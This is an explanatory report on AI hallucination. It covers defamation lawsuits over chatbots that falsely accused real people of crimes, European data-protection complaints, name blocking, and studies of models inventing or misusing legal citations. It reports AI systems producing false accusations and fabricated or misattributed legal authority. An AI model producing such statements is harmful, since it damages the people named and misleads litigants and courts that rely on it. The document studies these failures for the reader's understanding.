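Google replied that Starbuck hadn't disclosed what the letters said or explained how Google could have fixed the problem. It also objected that he had notified its lawyers instead of the people responsible for the AI's output. That objection matters because a claimant must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for a publication acted with actual malice. With a newspaper article, those people are the writer and editors. Adams found little case law on who they are when software writes the statement, and left the question open until both sides have exchanged evidence.

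Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built its AI to harm people its executives disagree with politically. His source is again the chatbot, which allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not, without evidence, rule out that the AI could understand its own design. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) was still discussing it as an open question in September 2026. The admission deserves little weight, because a chatbot can invent a confession the same way it invents a false biography. Internal documents or testimony from Google's engineers would be far better evidence.

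The ignored warnings are a stronger argument, but a company that knows its chatbot has invented one crime doesn't necessarily know that it will invent a different one next month, and Starbuck's 22 outputs contain many different accusations. Keene's case is simpler because he alleges that the same claim was repeated. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that it apologised, calling the statements AI errors. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that on 15 June 2026, about a year after the first overview, another one described him as serving a life sentence in Butner.

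Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists other new allegations. Overviews called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He says he never sold guns or ran a drug operation of that kind. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October. Keene, too, will have to prove actual malice.

### What harm followed?

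In the clearest case of practical loss, the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI Overview wrongly called him a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026 and ended the suit on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026). The notice ending the suit gives no reason, and neither side answered Ridder's questions.

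MacIsaac argued that the AI Overview had a "defective design". This approach treats the false statement as the result of a faulty product, so a court would ask whether Google should have released the product in that form, rather than what anyone there knew about MacIsaac. It might help people who have no warning before the damage occurs. But it resembles the negligence argument that failed in *Walters*, and no court ruled on it in MacIsaac's case.

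Walters admitted in sworn testimony that the false summary had caused him no actual damage. He also couldn't seek punitive damages because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction. Cason treated the lack of recoverable damages as another reason to rule against him.

Starbuck mainly alleges emotional harm. He says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Google argued that the law in Tennessee, where he lives, doesn't presume that defamation causes damage. Adams found that emotional distress could count as damage under that law, so the claim could continue. No one has proven that false AI output contributed to any of the threats.

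Starbuck had already sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the Capitol attack. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Under the settlement, Meta hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. The company didn't disclose the full terms, so the outcome is weak evidence of what a court would have decided. It may reflect Starbuck's public influence, which few other people could bring to a negotiation.

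### The European duty of accuracy

European data protection law offers another route, which does not require proof of actual malice or a damaged reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, taking into account what they use it for, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can also demand that false data about themselves be corrected and, in some circumstances, erased.

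In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. He had committed no such crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details could have convinced a neighbour or an employer that the rest was about him.

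In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and that a small warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

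A task force of European data protection authorities had also said in May 2024 that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability was useful but did not by itself satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. Disclaimers may therefore protect a company less under the GDPR than they did in Georgia.

### Why companies block names

An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block all other information about them.

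A wrong birthday is harder to correct in a language model than in a newspaper archive, because the model has no single line to edit. Changing the numbers it learned in training may fix the answer to one wording of a question but not another. The model may not even contain a stored mistake to remove. If it never learned the date, it may generate a new one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 apparently did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A developer can train the model to decline such questions or give it the correct date through retrieval, but neither guarantees that the error won't return.

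In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, the mayor it had falsely accused of bribery, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had falsely accused of sexual misconduct. Blocking works regardless of what the model has learned, because separate software checks the text for a name and stops the answer when it finds one.

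Blocking a name protects the person from new false statements, but it also blocks all the true ones and affects everyone who shares the name. ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, until OpenAI removed the block. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter can also miss a false claim if the answer identifies someone by their job or a misspelled name.

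Google made a broader withdrawal after Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, complained to its chief executive in October 2025 about Gemma, a family of models that Google offers to developers. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma invented an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation existed and that her campaign for the state senate was in 1998. The links that Gemma supplied did not support the story.

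Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. It removed the model from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but kept it available to developers through other channels. The removal made it harder for casual users to see the false claim, but did not correct what the model might produce about Blackburn elsewhere.

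## How often do chatbots invent or misstate law when they answer from memory?

In a 2024 study, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 58% of questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. But when a 2024 version of GPT-4o drafted legal documents, only about 1% of its citations were non-existent or mismatched. By November 2026, the best models almost never invented sections of Thai statutes. Models misuse real law more often than they invent it. In a test published in October 2026, 15 models named the wrong provision in 45% of their citations to Colombian law.

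### Questions about US court decisions

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 with more than 800,000 questions about federal court decisions. The sample included 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the trial-level district courts. All four models are now obsolete, so the patterns in their errors are more useful today than the error rates.

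The easiest of the 14 tasks required basic facts about a decision, such as which court issued it and which judge wrote it. Harder tasks required a quotation, an earlier case the decision cites, or the year the Supreme Court overruled it. The most complex required determining whether two decisions agree or what a decision held. Existing databases supplied the right answers for nine of the tasks. The widely quoted error rates, from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, cover only those nine.

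These are GPT-4's error rates on seven of them, after it had seen three example answers:

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the case is real | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Name the court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Give the reporter citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Name the opinion's author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Quote from the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
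| Say whether it affirmed or reversed | 45% | 50% | not asked |

The 58% is therefore an average over questions of very different difficulty. Every case in the test was real, so a model could get a perfect score on the top row by always answering yes, and GPT-3.5 came close to doing so. GPT-4 got about half of the affirm-or-reverse questions wrong, as random guessing would. Llama 2's 88% includes an odd failure in which it denied the existence of virtually all 15,000 cases after seeing three example answers.

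Dahl and colleagues don't count an abstention as a hallucination, which may explain some strange results. When they asked GPT-3.5 to quote appeals court decisions, its error rate was 0% without example answers in the prompt and 100% with them. It can't have memorised all 5,000 decisions, so it probably declined to quote them until the prompt included example answers.

### Prominent courts and prominent cases

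Averaged over the nine tasks, the models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court decisions and the most on district court decisions. This is partly because the lower courts offer more possible answers. There are 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts, whereas *U.S. Reports* publishes only Supreme Court decisions, so a citation to it identifies the court. GPT-4 was an exception when it had to supply reporter citations, making the most errors on Supreme Court cases, perhaps because it declined to answer more often when the case was obscure.

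Among the appeals courts, the models did best on decisions from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and nearby states. They also did well on the Second and Third Circuits, which are influential in business law. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally regard it as the most influential appeals court.

Dahl and colleagues measured each Supreme Court case's prominence by how central it is in the network of citations between decisions. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply among the most prominent tenth of cases. Later researchers found the same link between prevalence and accuracy for academic authors. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and struggled with the oldest and newest ones. These detailed Supreme Court results don't support the paper's introduction, which says the models did better on newer cases.

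When asked who wrote an opinion, the models named a few justices too often. For Llama 2 it was Joseph Story, and for PaLM 2 it was John McLean, both nineteenth-century justices.

### Finding errors without an answer key

The researchers had no database of holdings that software could check a chatbot's answers against. So for this task and four others, they asked each model the same question twice, at a setting that lets answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If one answer says a court allowed a lawsuit and the other says the court dismissed it, at least one must be false.

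Dahl and colleagues used 100 cases from each level of court for these tasks. GPT-4's answers about a case's holding contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of district court cases.

They describe such rates as lower bounds, because a model that repeats a mistake never contradicts itself. For example, GPT-4's answers about what happened after a Supreme Court decision conflicted in only 8% of cases, because its usual answer was that the litigation had ended there. In fact, the Supreme Court sends many cases back to a lower court.

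The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. A contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so a contradiction rate of 60% guarantees errors in only 30% of individual answers. In practice, the method also missed many errors. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton team that sorted citation errors into five kinds, later checked 300 of the stated holdings on Westlaw. The contradiction test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were false. The test implied an error rate of 62% for this sample, but the actual rate was 86%.

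Dahl and colleagues also measured how closely the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They collected ten more answers to each question and treated the share that agreed with the model's main answer as its confidence. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four, but its average gap was 19 points.

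### Questions that contain a mistake

Dahl and colleagues also asked about things that never happened. They asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented in the case, and asked when the Supreme Court had overruled decisions it has never overruled.

GPT-4 accepted the invented dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, and it supplied a year for 53% of the invented overrulings. PaLM 2 accepted almost every false premise. Llama 2 accepted no more than 3% of them, but often only because it claimed that the real case or judge did not exist.

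This weakness matters most for self-represented litigants, who may begin with a mistaken idea of the law and have no lawyer to correct it. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one such litigant. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal tests generally overstate how well models would serve these litigants, because the people who write the questions have already picked out the relevant facts and put them in a sensible order. Someone without a lawyer may leave out an important fact or bury it in a long story.

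### Citations in drafted documents

Many people who submit invented cases to a court let a chatbot choose the cases, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata v. Avianca*. Liu and colleagues recreated this situation in an experiment published in June 2026.

The researchers collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. It lists the plaintiff's reasons and tells the model to cite relevant cases. They gave 92 such prompts to eight OpenAI models, each of which was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They don't describe a search step, so the models presumably answered from memory.

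The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw:

| Model | Non-existent or mismatched, as a share of citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best version of GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The increase between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001), but Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models, so the increase looks larger than it would against a typical GPT-4o version. GPT-5.1 still did far better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so 6.57% isn't a measurement of ChatGPT today.

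Newer models also cited more cases per document, so each document had more chances to contain an error. The eight models each answered 92 prompts, producing 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing a non-existent or mismatched one at GPT-4o's best rate, and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Both figures would be lower if errors tended to occur in the same documents, but GPT-5.1's could also be higher because its documents probably had more than 11 citations.

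The rates leave out misrepresentation, so a brief that cites only real cases would have an error rate of 0% even if those cases didn't support its argument.

The prompts may also have been easier than real ones. The researchers' examples set out the facts clearly in numbered points, the kind of preparation that Lou and Shin say self-represented litigants often can't do themselves.

### Why 58% and 1.23% don't conflict

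The two rates measure different mistakes. Dahl and colleagues counted it as an error if a model named the wrong author of an opinion, while Liu and colleagues checked only whether a citation led to a real case with the right name. The experiments match most closely on the task in which GPT-4 had to give the reporter citation of a named case. GPT-4 got between 27% and 69% of these citations wrong, depending on the court, which is still far above 1.23%.

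The models were different too. Dahl and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, while the 1.23% is for a version of GPT-4o from the following summer, so some of the gap may be due to general improvement in the models.

The most important difference is probably who chose the cases. Dahl and colleagues picked them at random, so a model had to answer about obscure decisions or decline. A model drafting a brief can use any decision that supports its point, and it may favour those whose names and numbers appeared together most often in its training text. A person who can list ten capital cities without a mistake may likewise do much worse when someone else picks the countries.

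Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results complicate it. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which later cases had cited a median of more than 500 times, but about a quarter of its citations were wrong. The GPT-4o models made the fewest errors, even though the median for the cases they cited was as low as 105. Citing famous cases is evidently not enough to avoid mistakes. GPT-4o may have learned more cases, or become better at matching a case's name with its volume and page.

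Both rates can be relevant to the same lawsuit. A litigant who asks a chatbot for a draft is in the situation Liu and colleagues recreated. A litigant who asks what a case cited by an opponent decided is closer to Dahl and colleagues' test, because someone else chose the case.

### Real provisions that don't support the claim

Tests of other countries' law include some newer models, and one of these tests also measures how often models misuse real sources. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Students and lawyers wrote the questions, and experts reviewed them.

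For 350 of the questions, the researchers checked all 5,140 citations of numbered provisions. In 53.2%, the provision was correct; in 45.2%, it was real but did not support the claim; and in 1.6%, it did not exist. Checking only for non-existent provisions would therefore have missed more than 95% of the bad citations. Fan and colleagues also found, using their HalluHard test, that models misuse real sources more often than they invent them.

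GPT-5.4 cited the correct provision 90.3% of the time, while an older Nemotron model from Nvidia did so 23.1% of the time. Several of the 15 models were old or small, so the 45.2% average is too pessimistic for the leading chatbots.

GPT-5.4's own score needs some caution because GPT-5.4 also graded the citations. A legal expert and two students checked a sample of its verdicts without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether an answer contained a bad citation in 91% of cases. In the rest, GPT-5.4 had missed a bad citation, so the true share of bad citations may be somewhat higher than reported.

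Manrique and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.4, the judge, favoured its own answers. It scored answers more harshly than the human graders did, and the gap was larger for its own answers than for those of the other models. But these scores were for overall quality. If GPT-5.4 misstates what an article covers because of an error in its training, the same error could make it miss the mistake when it grades.

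The models did worse on exact details than on legal concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's answer, they averaged 0.51 on questions about the difference between two concepts and 0.24 when they had to identify the judge behind a ruling. GPT-4 had also done very badly at naming who wrote US opinions. Four of the ten hardest questions asked for articles of the same 2022 law on conciliation.

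A second chatbot isn't a reliable check on the first. On the multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of these questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

### The newest models on Thai statutes

The most recent results come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of Thai law with a public leaderboard. As of 13 November 2026, it covered 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family. For each question, a model receives the facts and date of a real court decision and must give the outcome, the reasoning and the applicable sections of law.

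The researchers compared the cited sections with a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws. They counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section, and left out citations that the database couldn't settle. These are the five lowest counts when the models answered from memory:

| Model | Sections cited | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
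| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a commercial model that the Chinese company Z.ai trained specially for legal work, invented 11.1%, only a little less than the 14.9% invented by the general model it is based on. With a search tool, all 13 commercial models invented none or almost none.

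Small open models did much worse from memory. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. Across all 33 models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

A model that never invents a section can still choose the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared each model's citations with the sections the court had relied on. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls when a model misses one of the court's sections or adds others. From memory, the commercial models other than GLM scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Not all of the mismatch is error, because a section the court didn't mention may still be relevant. When whole answers were graded by the standard of the Thai bar exam, Claude Fable 5.1 got 7.4 out of 10 from memory, while no open model got more than 3.9.

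A model can also use the right section but the wrong version of its text. In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the relevant section did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model said the sister should be paid when it was given the current text, but it reached the court's answer when it was given the text from the time.

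The model that favoured the sister gave an outdated answer rather than an invented one. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that Parliament has since changed or repealed.

### Well-known and less-known statutes

A model can also be much more accurate about one law than about another on the same subject. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, July 2026) tested three free models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Super, on the GDPR and on Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which covers many of the same matters. The models received each question in English and Arabic, and the instructions allowed them to answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

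When Alrajeh asked models which article covers a given matter, they were right 94–100% of the time for the GDPR. For the Saudi law, they were right only 7–40% of the time and gave a wrong article number 60–77% of the time. The language of the question made no consistent difference, so asking in English would help little, because the models lacked knowledge of the Saudi law.

Most of these wrong answers, which Alrajeh calls fabrications, cited real articles about something else. When a question had a correct article, 40% of the wrong answers were within three articles of it. The Saudi law has only 43 articles, so even a guess will usually match a real one.

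The models did worst on rules that exist outside the law itself. For example, the Saudi 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach is in separate regulations, but the models attributed it to an article of the law in six of only nine answers to questions of this kind. They also accepted 19% of the false premises in the test, such as a claim that an article covers a subject it doesn't. GPT-4's rates in 2024 were much higher, but the questions were different.

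The models' stated confidence was no help. They gave 91% of the wrong citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses because of limits on free use, and only 55 of those came from Gemini. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance. Alrajeh also did not test the leading paid models, so we can learn little about them from these results.

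### Statutes and precedents

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) allows a direct comparison between statutes and court decisions. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 189 answers to essay questions from the Japanese bar exam. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent and marked it as a hallucination if the reference was false or the quoted content contradicted the original.

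| Source mentioned | Mentions | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 2,575 | 381 | 14.8% |
| Precedents | 441 | 295 | 66.9% |

Two in three references to precedents were false. The set-up somewhat exaggerates the gap between precedents and statutes. For a third of the answers, the prompt included the text of the relevant statutes, so the models weren't working purely from memory, but they received no such help with precedents. One person did all the checking, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

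In Choi and colleagues' results, o3 produced about 80% of all the hallucinated references. It mentioned legal sources more than four times as often as GPT-4o, and 30% of its mentions were false, compared with 11% of GPT-4o's. As on OpenAI's PersonQA test, o3 offered more information than other models and got more of it wrong. Legal experts still gave o3's essays much higher marks, about 30 out of 100 compared with 17 for GPT-4o's, which shows that a better legal essay can contain more false references.

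One likely reason for the gap between statutes and precedents is that courts and lawyers may apply the same article of a civil code in thousands of disputes, while most decisions are rarely cited later. Thai courts show how concentrated the use of statutes can be, since the whole Thai test draws on 298 of the country's 5,912 laws.

When a model lacks the correct reference, it tends to produce a real but irrelevant article for a statute, and a non-existent or mismatched citation for a case. Articles of a statute are numbered consecutively, so a model that gets the law's name right but the article number wrong can still cite a real provision. The volume and page numbers of a US decision follow no such sequence, and they must also match the names of the parties.

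This makes invention rates hard to compare across the two kinds of law. GPT-5.1's 6.57% for US cases and Claude Fable 5.1's zero for Thai statutes come from different tasks as well as different models. The Thai result covers only citations to statutes, so it doesn't show how often Fable would invent a precedent.

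## How much does access to search, a legal database or the document itself help?

Retrieval prevents most citations to sources that don't exist, but it is much less effective at stopping models from misdescribing real ones. Fan and colleagues found in February 2026 that web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0% on research questions. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of its claims. On legal questions, search helped Opus moderately and GPT-5.2 not at all.

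The evidence on people is mixed too. Web browsing removed most of gpt-5-thinking's errors in biographies, but search barely helped the 2024 models in WildHallucinations.

### From question to cited answer

A system with retrieval usually works in five steps:

1. Query: software turns the user's question into a search, often by converting it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Search: the software compares the query with documents in a database or on the web and ranks the closest matches.
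3. Selection: it picks the passages that look most useful.
4. Answer: the language model receives those passages together with the question and writes a reply.
5. Citation: the model, or separate software, links statements in the reply to their sources.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates retrieval with the year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided. The software looks up the case in a legal database and gives the model the year, and the model only has to copy it. This works just as well for an obscure case, so retrieval should help most where the model's memory is weakest.

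Most legal research is harder than looking up a year. Courts develop rules over many decisions, so an answer may have to combine several. Search software mostly looks for similar wording, but wording alone doesn't show whether a decision applies in the user's state or whether a later court has overruled it.

### Wrong, overruled and misread cases

Sometimes the search finds the wrong material. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. A bar exam question in another test asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but a tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, retrieved material about motions to dismiss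 in bankruptcy and patent cases. Searches for a person can similarly return pages about someone else with the same name.

Other searches find a case that is no longer good law. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test to abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes the old test. No court has overturned *Reynolds*, so checking only its status would not have revealed the error. The tool also presented a California rule on car searches as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled that rule.

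A model can misread a case even when it has the right one. In *Robers v. United States*, which involved a loan obtained by fraud, the Supreme Court held that a bank does not get back part of its money merely by receiving the property that secured the loan. Westlaw's AI tool cited *Robers* for the opposite rule. In another answer, it wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner.

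The citation step can hide such errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, users had no source to check for the statements most likely to be false.

### Testing commercial legal tools

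These examples come from the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so they couldn't later select the questions that produced the most errors. The set had 80 general legal questions, 70 about a particular court or period, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise. One false premise was that a pedestrian could commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

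Researchers tested three tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research could search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw is a Thomson Reuters product, searched only articles and guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to answer from memory.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, so their definition covers misrepresentation. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They classed the same answer with no citation as "incomplete", along with refusals.

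The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated (of all questions) | Hallucinated (of complete answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 45–50% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did from memory. But when they gave a direct answer, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

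Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The extra length probably explains part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate.

The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which had often misled older models in Dahl and colleagues' study. GPT-4 also handled these questions well without retrieval, so better models or different questions may explain the improvement.

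People graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, reviewed 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). That is good agreement for legal analysis, but it shows that lawyers can disagree about whether a source supports a statement.

The tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could often infer what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Westlaw often found relevant material but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so better search alone would not have fixed most of its errors.

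### How the companies replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), from the legal technology site LawNext, called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair for that reason. But Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported that the researchers had repeatedly asked Thomson Reuters for access and been refused. When they later tested the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often as the others.

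Replying for Thomson Reuters, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal tests had found the tool about 90% accurate. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found a higher error rate because it included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

LexisNexis' chief product officer told Artificial Lawyer that the company's own data also suggested a much lower rate. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* emphasised the tool's lead over Ask Practical Law AI and said the company promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection".

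That promise doesn't cover whether the answer is true. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The answer was false, but by LexisNexis' standard the citation was free of hallucination because the link worked.

Dahn's point about the questions is reasonable, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones and say their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. But the tools also hallucinated on ordinary research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The companies' figures are hard to compare with these results because neither company had published its internal data, as a critic quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out.

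### Newer tools and a trial with law students

The rates of 17% and 33% are for older products. LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel for Westlaw that August. LLRX, an online journal about legal research and technology, describes *United States v. Farris*, a case involving the newer Westlaw product. In that April 2026 decision, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, though all the authorities the brief cited were real. One brief can't show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, but these are the kinds of error that tend to remain when a tool uses retrieval.

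A tool's error rate also doesn't show how many mistakes end up in a person's finished work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a randomised controlled trial. The researchers recruited 127 law students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota, according to the Michigan law school magazine Law Quadrangle (2025). Each student completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval) and two with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model without retrieval). The researchers randomly assigned the tools to tasks.

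According to the summary of the results in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), students using Vincent had about the same hallucination rate as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced additional hallucinations. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

This is encouraging evidence for retrieval, because the students saved time without adding errors. However, Vincent and o1-preview differed in more than retrieval, so the trial can't show how much of the difference in results retrieval caused. Both tools date from 2024, and practising lawyers under deadline pressure may check less carefully than students who know researchers will examine their work.

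### Web search in a longer conversation

Fan and colleagues designed their main HalluHard test to resemble conversations with a general chatbot. They took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' material and had a model write 50 more based on past California bar exams. Other questions concerned research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another model read the conversation and asked a natural follow-up question, making three questions in all. The chatbot had to cite a source for every factual claim, including the exact page for legal authorities.

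The researchers used 100 conversations each for law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims from every answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. Their automated judge, based on GPT-5-mini, searched the web for each claim, opened the most promising pages and PDFs, and selected up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then checked whether the source existed as cited and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

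Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims to test the judge. It agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the content was supported. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. The claims all came from ten answers to research questions, so the judge's accuracy on court decisions is unknown. It might miss support that appears elsewhere in a long opinion.

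The judge also followed strict rules, failing any citation that gave the right case but the wrong year and any description that the source only partly supported. A lawyer might consider some of these errors minor.

These are the shares of cited claims that the judge marked as hallucinated:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 from memory | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking from memory | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
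|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |

GPT-5.2's small increase on legal questions could easily be chance, but search clearly did not give it the large improvement it had in the other subjects. One reason may be that bar exam questions involve well-established rules, which models already know fairly well. Without search, both models made far fewer errors on law than on research papers, so there were fewer for search to correct.

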